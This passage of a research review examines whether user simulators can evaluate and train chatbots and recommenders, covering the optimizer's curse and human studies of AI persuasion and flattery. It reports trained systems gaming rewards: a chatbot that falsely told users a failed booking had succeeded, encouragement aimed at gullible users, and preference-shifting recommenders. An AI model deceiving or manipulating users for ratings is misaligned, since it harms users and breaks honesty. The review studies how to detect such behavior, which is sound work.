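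- **Adaptation:** One new agent had instructions to repeat actions that the real programmer had objected to, and another had instructions to avoid them. The score combined the share of goals that an agent met with the number of messages the simulated programmer had to send. The agent that avoided the actions won 52 tasks, lost 23 and tied 14.

The replication scores are low considering that language models built the simulator after reading the programmer's messages from the whole session, including the replies it then had to reproduce. When the simulator wrote three replies in a row, its similarity score fell to 44.9.

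Only the adaptation test involved new policies, and nobody knows what the real programmers would have told those agents. The researchers assumed that an agent that avoids a known irritation should need less correction. This is reasonable, but it only lets them check the direction of the change, not its size. The agents' own performance also affects the score, because an agent that avoids mistakes may meet more goals whatever the user says. Still, the win rate, counting ties as half, was 66.3% with this simulator and between 50.6% and 55.6% with three others, so the simulated programmer's reactions probably account for part of the difference.

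Kim and colleagues also found that in 52% of replays, their simulated programmer asked for work that the real one had never requested, a problem that similarity scores can hide. The SWE-Together simulator had the opposite problem of intervening too little. When a new agent left the recorded path, the script often had no suitable message, and in 96% of replays the simulator at least once let the agent carry on where the real programmer had stepped in.

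A small study provides more direct evidence. Sixteen programmers supplied their sessions and read replays in which their simulated selves worked with other agents. They marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Unlike the similarity test, this study could assess replies to agents that the programmers hadn't used in the original session. But agreeing with a reply after reading it is easier than predicting it, and people may not know what they would have said.

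### How far is a bad assistant from a manipulative one?

None of these studies tested a manipulative policy. The bad recommender and the terse assistant were new to the simulators, but they mostly increased reactions that ordinary systems also cause. People sometimes reported frustration with the helpful recommender too, so the simulators fitted to it had examples of dissatisfied shoppers and mainly had to reproduce that behavior more often to react realistically to the bad one. A manipulative policy may produce situations that the log has no examples of.

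Bad service makes people less satisfied, and they complain or leave, whereas manipulation can make them more satisfied, at least for a while. A simulator that correctly predicts that irrelevant fun facts annoy people may still be wrong about which people would reward a chatbot for encouraging harmful habits, as in the experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, or about how that encouragement would affect them.

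Manipulation can also take longer than these tests allow. Most human conversations with the clothing recommenders lasted three turns or fewer. The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained took about a quarter of a 30-item session to harden users' preferences. It also adapted to each user's politics, while the bad recommender followed the same instructions with everyone. A test that uses short conversations and the same instructions for every user can miss errors that appear only after a long sequence of recommendations chosen for a particular person.

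The simulator that did best with the terse assistant had been given that assistant's instructions. This method could fail with a chatbot that learns from people's ratings to manipulate them, because its instructions can stay the same as it learns and would not describe what it had learned. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest that developers who can't see an assistant's instructions could write a summary of its observed behavior, but the summary would mention manipulation only if someone had already noticed it.

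A more basic limitation is that the simulated programmers don't react to anything an agent does unless the recorded session contains relevant evidence. In Kim and colleagues' example, the simulated programmer ignores code comments if the real one never reacted to any. By the same rule, flattery or any other manipulation by a new agent would have no effect on the simulated programmer if the original agent never tried it.

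## What happens when a policy is optimized against the simulator?

Unlike the bad recommender and the terse assistant, an optimized policy is chosen because it scored well in simulation. A program tries many policies on simulated users and keeps the one with the highest score. A policy can score highly because it is good or because the simulator overestimates it, so the search favors policies that the simulator overestimates.

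### The optimizer's curse

Suppose 100 chatbot policies each satisfy 50% of real users. A simulator estimates the rate for each policy, and its errors are independent and normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 4 points. The estimate for any policy chosen in advance is right on average. But the developer keeps the policy with the highest estimate, and the largest of 100 such errors averages 2.5 standard deviations, so the winner seems to satisfy about 60% of users. With 10,000 policies, the largest error averages about 3.9 standard deviations, and the winner seems to satisfy about 65%. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

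For $n$ policies, the constants that Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*, use for the largest of $n$ normal draws lead to the approximation

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{largest error}]}{\sigma}\approx\sqrt{2\ln n}-\frac{\ln\ln n+\ln 4\pi-1.154}{2\sqrt{2\ln n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. This gives 2.56 for 100 policies and 3.87 for 10,000, close to the exact values of 2.51 and 3.85. The overestimate grows slowly, since a hundred times as many policies add only about 1.3 standard deviations. It is also smaller when some policies really are better than others, as Smith and Winkler confirmed in a 2007 correction to their paper, because the winner then owes more to its quality and less to luck.

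Gelman (2026), in the post *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse affects the estimate, not the decision. With errors like these, the policy with the highest score is still the best choice, but the developer should expect it to perform worse than its score suggests. If the policies' true satisfaction rates had a standard deviation of 3 points and the errors had one of 4, only 9/(9 + 16), or 36%, of a policy's apparent advantage would be real on average. A policy that scored 10 points above average would probably be about 3.6 points better than average.

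Testing the winner on new simulated sessions removes chance error, but not mistakes in the simulator's response function.

### Why systematic errors are worse

Unlike independent errors, a simulator's systematic errors push the search for a better policy in a consistent direction. For example, let $f$ be the share of a chatbot's messages that flatter the user. Suppose that (60 − 20$f$)% of real users are satisfied, because flattery gradually puts them off, but the simulator predicts (60 + 20$f$)%.

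If the logging policy flattered users in 2% of messages, the simulator would predict 60.4% satisfaction where the log showed 59.6%, a difference that few developers would notice. For a new policy that flattered users in 10% of messages, the prediction would be 4 points too high. But every increase in flattery raises the simulated score, so an optimizer that improves the policy in small steps will continue until every message is flattering. The simulator then predicts 80% satisfaction, but the real rate is 40%.

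The optimizer would have reached this policy even without chance errors in the simulated scores, and running more simulated sessions would only have strengthened the evidence for moving in the wrong direction. The final policy is also much worse than the one the developers started with. Shrinking its score toward an average wouldn't fix that, because the simulator ranks the policies in reverse order.

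### Flight-booking strategies that worked on the wrong callers

Dialogue researchers ran into this problem early. They commonly tested a learned strategy on the same simulated callers they had used to train it. *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, 2005) also tested strategies on simulated callers that weren't used in training.

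They fitted the bigram, Levin and Pietquin models to the 697 Communicator dialogues and trained one strategy against each. The system had to obtain and confirm four details of a flight: the two cities, the date and the time. In training, it earned 20 points for completing the booking and lost one for each action. For evaluation, it earned 25 points for each detail obtained and another 25 for each one confirmed, and again lost one per action.

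The strategy trained on bigram callers averaged 129.9 with those callers. The best of the four original systems had averaged 108.2 with real people, so the learned strategy looked about 20% better. It averaged only 62.9 with Pietquin callers. In many situations the strategy repeated a detail back to the caller without asking anything. Bigram callers tended to reply anyway, because the model's training data included real callers' replies to turns that combined such a confirmation with something else. Levin and Pietquin callers usually stayed silent, so the system wasted many turns.

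Strategies trained on the Levin and Pietquin models did well with all three kinds of simulated caller. But when the researchers read the strategies, they found that all three opened by asking for all four details at once. On average, the strategies asked for more than 90% of the missing details at each step, compared with 24% to 43% for the original systems. Real callers would probably have misunderstood, given answers that were hard to recognize, or hung up. None of the models allowed for this, so testing across them couldn't reveal the problem.

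Schatzmann and colleagues also checked the strategies against 643 real dialogues. Dialogues that more closely resembled the Pietquin strategy tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28. No system in the log behaved like the learned strategies, so this check couldn't show how callers would respond to being asked four questions at once.

### Trained on simulated users, tested on people

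Suh and colleagues studied this question with real users. They trained copies of a small assistant against different simulators and kept the rest of the training the same. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. The reward was the average score that two other language models gave each conversation.

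The table gives those scores on a scale of 0 to 100. The last row is for the simulator built from later conversations, which played no part in training.

| Simulated user in the test | Original assistant | Trained with role-playing user | Trained with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned, later data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

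The two trained assistants improved by almost the same amount with their own training simulators, 20.0 and 21.6 points. Then 283 people worked on writing tasks with pairs of assistants and chose the better response at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original 58.1% of the time (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.8%), but preferred the one trained with the role-playing simulator only 50.6% of the time (46.5% to 54.9%), which is not a detectable improvement over the original.

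Testing on a second simulator correctly identified the better assistant, and Suh and colleagues suggest it as a practical substitute for a user study. It was less reliable for measuring the size of the improvement. With both fine-tuned simulators, the assistant trained with the role-playing user scored about 12 points higher than the original, although people had no clear preference between the two. Some mismatch is possible because a judge's score and a person's preference are different measures. The judges also supplied the training reward, so an assistant that had learned to produce responses they rate highly could score well with any simulated user. On a separate benchmark with different judges, the assistant's win rate over the original was only 55.4%.

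More realistic users in training don't guarantee a better policy. *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deleted random sentences from simulated customers' replies to imitate people who leave things out. An agent trained with a 40% deletion rate completed 39.2% of retail tasks, compared with 41.2% for one trained on complete replies. With ordinary training methods, any benefit from the incomplete replies was no larger than the variation between runs. A method that gave the agent credit for individual steps did help on another set of tasks.

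Bao and colleagues also ran a small cross-test with two sizes of simulator. After four passes through the training tasks, the agents did better with their own simulators, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, but after eight passes the order had reversed. In another part of the study, three runs of a single setup differed by as much as 6.1 points. One cross-test of one trained agent is therefore weak evidence of whether it has overfitted to its simulator.

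Other researchers have used logged choices or checklists to evaluate systems trained on simulated users. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, trained a recommender on the star ratings that a frozen simulator predicted. They tested whether it could pick from a list the item a real user had preferred. This is a better test than scoring the recommender with the same simulator, but it can't show how people would react to a long series of its recommendations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used the simulated user's assessment of each response as the reward, and a Gemini model then checked the trained assistants' answers against a list of requirements. Such a checklist can catch an assistant that pleases the simulated user without doing the task, but it can't confirm that the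 same things would please real users.

### Where the manipulable users came from

An optimizer responds to reward the same way whether the simulated user's weakness is one real people have or one a programmer invented. How much we can learn about people from a simulated manipulation therefore depends on where the user model came from and what the researchers checked it against.

Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote by hand the polarization rule that their recommender exploited, and whether exploiting it increases clicks depends on the rule's strength. Showing their strong left-wing user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one lowers expected clicks by 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.1. If 20 recommendations remain and all of them will be left-wing, the switch increases total expected clicks only if it raises the later click rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. If the real effect were one point, the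 recommender would gain no clicks by polarizing users.

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between a recommender that could gain by changing users' preferences and one that has learned to do so. By their definition, a recommender exploits this opportunity if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect preferences. Their learning method, which is guaranteed to converge on the best policy, repeatedly arrived at the polarizing strategy. Yet manipulating users this way earned very little more reward than a crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had received the most clicks per recommendation.

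The experiment is good evidence about what a click-maximizing recommender will do if opposing articles polarize people strongly enough, but Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the size of that effect instead of measuring it. In *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, Rieser and Lemon raise a similar objection to earlier dialogue research, where hand-written parts of the simulation made it hard to tell whether a strategy's success came from the data.

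Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, built two layers of simulation. The first is a set of reference users who stand in for real people. They follow a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people drift toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. The second is a neural network that simulates the reference users. The researchers logged 10,000 sessions of ten choices each under a mixture of recommenders, then trained the network on 7,500 of them.

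The network passed two validation tests. On logged sessions outside its training data, it estimated preferences almost as well as a method that was given the reference users' rule. It also closely reproduced how their preferences changed under a recommender that chose at random, although it had no data from that recommender.

The researchers then optimized recommenders against each layer and evaluated every recommender on both layers. Engagement measures how well the items users choose fit their current preferences. The combined score also counts how well those items fit the preferences users started with and the ones they would have developed with random recommendations. A recommender that raises engagement by changing users' preferences can therefore have a low combined score. The researchers trained the penalized recommenders on the combined score and the others on engagement alone.

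| Recommender | Engagement, reference users | Engagement, network's estimate | Combined, reference users | Combined, network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on reference users | 7.49 | 5.58 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on network | 6.40 | 6.49 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalized, trained on reference users | 5.28 | 5.42 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Penalized, trained on network | 5.48 | 5.78 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

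For the unpenalized recommender trained on the network, the network estimated engagement almost exactly, but its estimate of the combined score was more than twice the true value. Most of that error came from the comparison with random recommendations, which the network estimated at 1.48 when the true value was −1.83. Although the network had predicted users' preferences well under the random policy, it greatly underestimated how much the recommender changed its users.

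The network still correctly ranked the penalized recommenders far above the unpenalized ones, so it would have been useful for choosing between them. Carroll and colleagues say they designed the setting so that recommenders would act on their incentive to manipulate users. They made users with certain preferences more predictable, which rewarded recommenders for shifting users toward those preferences. The network learned this weakness from data, but the users in the data were simulated too.

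Williams and colleagues prompted language models, mostly the small Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to act as the users in their chatbot experiments. The model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's perspective. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. The researchers didn't compare these ratings with real users' ratings, partly because repeatedly deploying such a chatbot to vulnerable people would be expensive and ethically difficult.

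Some of the researchers' scenarios need stronger assumptions about people than others. In one, users ask whether they should try something harmful, such as gambling, and those who go ahead have a good experience that raises their later ratings. The researchers call this unrealistic. In another, a chatbot's booking tool always fails, but the user can't see the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers filtered out training conversations that another model judged harmful, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

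The booking result seems the most likely to carry over to people, because it depends more on missing information than on gullibility, and a real customer wouldn't see the failed tool call either. The simulated conversations ended before a customer could have arrived at the hotel and found no reservation, so they don't show how long a real customer would stay satisfied.

### Real weakness or simulator artifact?

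If a policy succeeds by manipulating simulated users, real users may share the weakness, or it may be an artifact of the simulator. Real users might also fall for the tactic less often, or only until they recognize it. The policy may also have exploited the way the reward is produced rather than the simulated user's behavior. For example, a phrase that makes a language model write "9" in answer to a rating prompt may have no effect on whether a person clicks a thumbs-up button.

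The evidence is even weaker because the optimizer found the tactic by searching. Suppose 50 possible tactics don't work on people, and each has an independent 5% chance of working on a given simulator by mistake. The chance that at least one works on the simulator is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. A capable optimizer will therefore nearly always find something to exploit, regardless of how people behave. Success on the simulator is stronger evidence when researchers chose the tactic in advance, for reasons unrelated to the simulator.

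A simulator can also make the opposite error and resist tactics that would influence people. In Carroll and colleagues' table, for example, the recommender optimized on the reference users reached an engagement of 7.49 by shifting their preferences, but the network predicted only 5.58. The network also overestimated the recommender's combined score, so it underestimated both how well the manipulation worked and how much it changed users. A recommender trained on the network reached an engagement of only 6.40 with the reference users, probably in part because the network didn't reward the more effective strategy.

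Optimization can't reveal that simulated users fail to respond to a tactic that works on real people, because training eliminates tactics that get no reward in simulation. Simulated users built on language models might well have this flaw, since developers train the models to be sensible and to avoid harmful requests. For example, such a model may not respond to encouragement to gamble as a person with a gambling problem would.

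A search that finds no manipulation is weak evidence that people are safe from the policy, because the optimizer may not have been good enough to find it. When Williams and colleagues tried to optimize over conversations of up to ten steps, training was so unstable that harmful behavior increased no more than in conversations of one or two steps.

### Testing on other simulators and reading the policy

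A second simulator helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the two simulators' errors are normal and equally large, with a correlation of $\rho$. When the first overrates a policy by 10 points, the second will overrate it by 10$\rho$ points on average. In the example with 100 equally good policies, the winner seemed to satisfy 60% of users. A second simulator would put it at 50% on average, the correct figure, if its errors were unrelated to the first's, and at 58% if the correlation were 0.8. The developer would probably take 58% as confirmation.

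It is therefore better to build the second simulator from different data and with a different method. Developers also have to avoid using it to select the policy. If they try many policies on it and keep the one that scores best, the optimizer's curse applies to its scores as well.

Reading the winning policy's sessions can reveal how it earns its reward, as it did for the flight-booking strategies. Researchers can also change one thing about the users and see how the policy's behavior changes. Following Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, they could retrain the policy on users whose preferences never change and look for recommendations that differ. Williams and colleagues gave their chatbot two nearly identical users, one with gullible traits, and it encouraged only the gullible one.

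Whether reviewers find the harmful behavior depends on which sessions they read. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no change in the chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable, because it behaved normally with everyone else. Language-model judges could detect its open encouragement of drug use or violence, but they often missed the subtler steering in the booking scenario.

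The cross-simulator test can't detect a flaw that all the simulators share, and people reading the sessions will catch it only if they know how real users differ from the simulated ones. Schatzmann and colleagues recognized the four simultaneous questions as a problem because they already knew something about telephone callers. If the simulated users all forgave any mistake after a warm apology, and the researchers found that believable, the sessions would look natural to them.

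Suh and colleagues' results suggest that agreement among simulators can be strong but misleading. They tested three role-playing simulators: one with instructions alone, one that started from real opening messages, and one with varied personas. All three rated the assistant trained on the simplest simulator 17 to 20 points above the original assistant, but people had no clear preference between the two assistants.

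## How can simulated responses to manipulation be checked against people?

Testing whether a tactic that works on simulated users also works on people requires measuring its effect on people. This is difficult because logs usually record what users clicked and typed but seldom what they believed or wanted, and researchers can't ethically manipulate people just to collect that data.

### What clicks leave out

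Behavior can change while attitudes stay the same. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and drew on its real recommendations. In three of their experiments, participants saw a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. Some were always offered two videos from each side, while others were offered three that agreed with the video they had just seen and one that didn't.

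The slanted menu changed what people watched. Liberals' share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points, and conservatives' share fell by 12. People choosing at random would also have shifted by about 12 points because the menu was different, so the click log alone doesn't show that viewers were becoming more partisan. The slanted menu barely changed participants' opinions. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only significant effects were 0.03 and 0.05, each in one group in one experiment.

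Attitudes can also change while behavior stays the same. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 consenting users for a week. One moved posts with hostile or antidemocratic political content further down the feed, and the other added about 11 such posts a day. On a scale from 0 to 100, feelings toward the opposing party warmed by 2.1 points with fewer of these posts and cooled by 2.5 with more. The researchers detected no change in likes, reshares or time spent on X. A simulator could therefore match all three measures and still miss the change in attitudes.

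In Meshi and colleagues' shopping study, outside judges could barely tell from a transcript how satisfied a shopper had been, even though conversations contain more information than clicks. Researchers therefore have to ask people directly, but ethical concerns limit what they can do to people before asking. Liu and colleagues avoided topics such as white nationalism and vaccine skepticism for ethical reasons. Williams and colleagues gave similar reasons for not testing their manipulative chatbot on vulnerable people.

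*Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, a paper on simulating specific individuals, lists the ability to simulate harmful scenarios without ethical risk as one attraction of language models. But these scenarios also have the least human data to check the simulations against.

### What experiments with people have measured

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of measurements. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, before and after talking to a language model that tried to persuade them. Compared with a control group, they moved an average of 9.4 points toward the model's position, and those who had initially disagreed moved 15.2 points. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and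 training would raise these figures to 15.9 and 26.5. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

Much of this was ordinary persuasion. The most effective prompt was to provide facts and evidence, which people can weigh. But in the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of the model's checkable claims were inaccurate, and people can't weigh evidence properly if it is false. In one condition, the researchers told a model to make information up. This did not make it more persuasive, but it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, so it was a weak test of how well lying works.

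Measurements like these may soon be out of date. Hackenburg and colleagues tested no models newer than early 2025, so their estimated maximum may be too low for current models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, top performers from a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions.

Flattery is closer to what a chatbot might learn from user ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two assistants, only one of which tended to endorse whatever the participant had done. After eight rounds, people with the flattering assistant rated themselves about 1.0 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship.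 They also trusted the assistant more and rated its responses 9% higher, so a developer who looked only at ratings would have seen an improvement.

Some of the difference may come from the other assistant, which could have talked people out of thinking they were right. The study also measured intentions rather than actions, and people who say they won't apologize sometimes do.

In a separate experiment by the same team, 804 people read about someone else's conflict and an AI response to it, then answered as if they were the person involved. The effects were larger, at 2.0 points for believing they were in the right and 1.5 for willingness to repair. The two experiments are only roughly comparable because they used different conflicts and formats, but the results suggest that people who only imagine being flattered may overstate its effect. A language model playing a user may overstate it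 for a similar reason.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people made financial or emotional decisions with either a neutral assistant or one designed to manipulate them covertly. The manipulative assistants relied mostly on gentle tactics. Making the user feel good accounted for 29.8% of the tactics in financial conversations and 45.8% in emotional ones. Guilt trips, gaslighting and false urgency together made up about 8% in each type of conversation, so the trial provides little evidence about how people respond to them.

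The share of participants who noticed signs of influence differed significantly between the neutral and manipulative assistants in the financial tasks, but not in the emotional ones. Comparing simulators with people on this measure would also be useful, because people who notice manipulation may resist it.

The type of belief change can matter as much as the amount. In a trial on health topics, Akbulut and colleagues compared two versions of a chatbot, one instructed to manipulate and one not, against a set of information cards. The version instructed to manipulate made people reverse their beliefs more often than the cards did. The other version was less likely than the cards to strengthen existing beliefs. A simulator that predicted only the average change in belief could miss both results.

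### Do simulated users change their minds as people do?

Researchers can show simulated users the same messages that people saw and compare how the two groups' beliefs change. A simulator may correctly predict the direction of the change but not its size. It may also get the average size right but be wrong about who changes and by how much.

Early results on predicting the direction of effects were encouraging. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the responses of Americans in 70 survey experiments with 105,165 participants. Simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.85 across 476 treatment effects, at least as good as human forecasters achieved.

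A correlation doesn't show whether the simulated effects are the right size. If every simulated effect were three times the real one, the correlation would still be 1. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* cites evidence that language models overestimate experimental effects and that their responses vary too little. Training on more human data may help. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on individual responses from 210 experiments, which improved their predictions for studies outside the training data.

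In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with specific people. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six language models then simulated each participant from that person's demographics, personality scores and initial opinions. The table compares real and simulated final opinions on a five-point scale.

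| Model | Average difference (human minus simulated) | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.119 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.073 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.058 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.055 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.021 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.011 | 0.82 |

GPT-5 mini came closest to the human average because its errors in opposite directions canceled out, but it had the second-largest error for individuals. With all six models, simulated opinions changed more often than people's did, but usually by less. A few people who change a great deal may suffer more harm from manipulation than many who change slightly, and a simulator that spreads the change evenly would miss those few.

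The models also failed to predict which comments a participant would find most convincing, with correlations close to zero. People disagreed with one another about this, so another person might not have predicted much better. But the models did not reproduce this disagreement, because they tended to prefer the same comments whichever participant they were playing.

These simulations also depended on having each person's real starting opinion. When the models had to estimate it from demographics and personality, they underestimated how many people held extreme views, and all six then got the final opinions significantly wrong. Pohl and colleagues warn that the same problem could build up in longer simulations, where each update starts from an opinion the model produced. This would make gradual manipulation hard to simulate.

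People can also choose which sources to keep listening to. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) puts language models through the same three stages as human participants: stating beliefs, updating them and deciding whom to follow. If simulated users can't drop a source, the simulation might overstate that source's long-term influence.

### A simulator that fits one persuader and fails with another

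Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, measured people's beliefs after every message in a conversation with GPT-5, which argued against their initial position. Of the 84 people analyzed, 44 moved by an average of 4 points out of 100. The other 40 moved by an average of 44 points, mostly early on, and then partly drifted back. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither group well. The split came from a clustering algorithm and mainly reflected how far people moved, so the groups may be two halves of a continuous range.

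The researchers then compared three simulated listeners. The first was a language model with an ordinary prompt, and the second also had a description of how the relevant beliefs were connected. The third, a belief network, stored a probability for each belief. A language model split each message into claims, a fixed rule raised or lowered the probabilities, and the language model wrote a reply based on the updated probabilities.

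The listeners faced GPT-5 and a crude persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. In the table, replay error is the average error in predicting people's beliefs from similar starting points, on a scale from 0 to 1. A language-model judge assigned the human-likeness scores. The last column shows how much more the listener moved with the crude persuader than with GPT-5.

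| Listener | Replay error | Human-likeness (0–100) | Extra movement from repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.151 | 80.0 | Not measured |
| Ordinary prompt | 0.145 | 64.7 | +0.076 |
| Prompt with related beliefs | 0.145 | 64.2 | +0.098 |
| Belief network | 0.143 | 81.3 | −0.069 |

The three simulators were almost equally good at predicting how people responded to GPT-5, at least on the one topic in the replay test. They differed much more with the crude persuader. One listener with an ordinary prompt stayed at about 3% belief that governments should have the right to censor the internet when talking with GPT-5, but rose to 92% with simple repetition. Replaying more conversations with GPT-5 would probably not have revealed this.

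No human participants talked to the crude persuader, so the study didn't measure how much repetition moves people. Moore and colleagues assume it isn't persuasive. Under that assumption, a jump of 89 points looks like an artifact, but a simulated effect of 3 or 4 points would be harder to dismiss. The simulator also affected the ranking of six persuaders. The crude one came second with the ordinary prompt, first with the prompt that described related beliefs, and last with the belief network.

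Language models also seem to misjudge particular persuasion tactics. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used online discussions in which the original poster confirms whether a reply changed their view. The models gave less weight than people did to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. Moore and colleagues similarly found that people changed their views less when messages relied more on authority, both in a small sample of their own and in 750 earlier debates. These are correlations, and other features of the messages might explain them. But they suggest that a simulated user may respond too strongly to a chatbot that claims expertise and too weakly to one that exploits loneliness or fear.

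A much narrower model of listeners did make useful predictions about a new persuasion policy. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a participant's belief would change. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With real people, this selection made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average, but stronger commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

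Choosing the replies that the predictor scored highest therefore exploited something real about people, at least with the open models. It also lowered those models' share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The predictor had learned from measured beliefs, which most logs don't contain. Choosing among 12 replies is also a much weaker search than training a whole policy, so it had fewer chances to find the predictor's mistakes.

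### Designs for collecting human data

**Consented laboratory studies** let researchers deceive people briefly and explain afterward. Moore and colleagues warned participants about contentious content, let them stop at any time, and told them only at the end that they had been talking to a language model. To apply such results to a real chatbot, researchers must assume that paid volunteers respond like people using it in private, and that the most vulnerable users, who may never volunteer or may be screened out, respond like everyone else. Debriefing also makes it harder to measure how long an effect lasts, because a later survey measures the combined effect of the manipulation and the correction.

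Researchers can test **small randomized doses** on people's ordinary feeds, as Piccardi and colleagues did, but to predict the effect of a large dose they have to assume how the effect grows. In that experiment, 23% more exposure to hostile posts cooled feelings by 2.5 points. If the effect grew in proportion, doubling the exposure would cool them by about 11 points. But reducing exposure by 91% warmed feelings by only 2.1 points, and extrapolating from that result, a doubling would cool them by only about 2 points. The margin of error is too wide to say which estimate is closer. Even if the effect is proportional, the confidence interval for the increased dose allows anything from about 0.7 to 21 points.

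Researchers also have to make an assumption about how emotional effects develop over time. The reordered feeds changed how angry and sad people felt while using X, but the survey after the experiment showed no lasting emotional effect. That could mean the effect of each post fades quickly, or that a week is too short to produce a lasting change.

Researchers can more easily justify removing a harmful influence than adding one, but they must then assume that removal reverses the effect, which may be wrong. *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, a Springer Nature news release, describes a study of nearly 5,000 X users. Turning on the algorithmic feed shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction, and the shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. Earlier large experiments that turned algorithms off had found little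 change in attitudes. A simulator fitted only to those experiments could therefore underestimate the effect of turning the algorithm on.

**Natural experiments** use changes that researchers didn't cause, so they can involve stronger or longer exposure. Suppose a software fault showed users in one region mostly alarming news for three months. Researchers could compare them with users elsewhere, but they would have to assume that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. They would also need surveys from before the fault, unless they could safely assume that the groups started with similar beliefs.

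Researchers often compromise by testing mild versions of a tactic. Cheng and colleagues used relatively low-stakes conflicts to limit distress. A researcher who uses mild cases to predict how flattery would affect someone with dangerous delusions has to assume that severe cases work the same way, only more strongly. But people might resist flattery when more is at stake, or a tactic might have little effect until it passes some threshold. Testing several mild levels is more informative than testing one because it lets researchers check whether the simulator predicts how the effect grows between levels.

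### Reporting a range

When these designs leave a question open, researchers can report every answer that the evidence allows. Economists call this partial identification, an approach that Charles Manski developed. For a user simulator, researchers would take all the user models that fit the log and satisfy their other assumptions, run the new policy with each one, and report the lowest and highest results:

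$$\left[\min_{m\in\mathcal{M}}V_m(\pi),\ \max_{m\in\mathcal{M}}V_m(\pi)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of acceptable user models, and $V_m(\pi)$ is the result that model $m$ predicts for policy $\pi$.

In the news app whose log never contains two alarming items in a row, the fatigue and escalation models fit the log equally well. So does any model in which the probability of clicking an alarming item right after another one lies between their values of 0.1 and 0.9. The prediction for ten alarming items in a row should therefore be a range of 1.2 to 8.4 clicks. Nothing in the log justifies reporting the midpoint of 4.8 as a single estimate. Dropping the assumed limits widens the range to the Manski bounds of 0.3 to 9.3.

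Even a wide range of predictions can settle some decisions. If the app's current feed gets 0.9 clicks per ten items, every acceptable model predicts that the alarming feed will get more. If it gets three, some models predict more clicks for the alarming feed and others predict fewer, so the log can't show which feed would get more.

A small experiment may narrow the range of expected clicks a lot or very little, depending on what researchers assume. Suppose 400 consenting users see two alarming items in a row, and 30% click the second. If a user's response depends only on the previous item, ten alarming items in a row should get about 2.6 to 3.4 clicks per user. If people might respond differently after three or four alarming items, the experiment measures only the response to the second item, and the range is still about 1.4 to 7.8.

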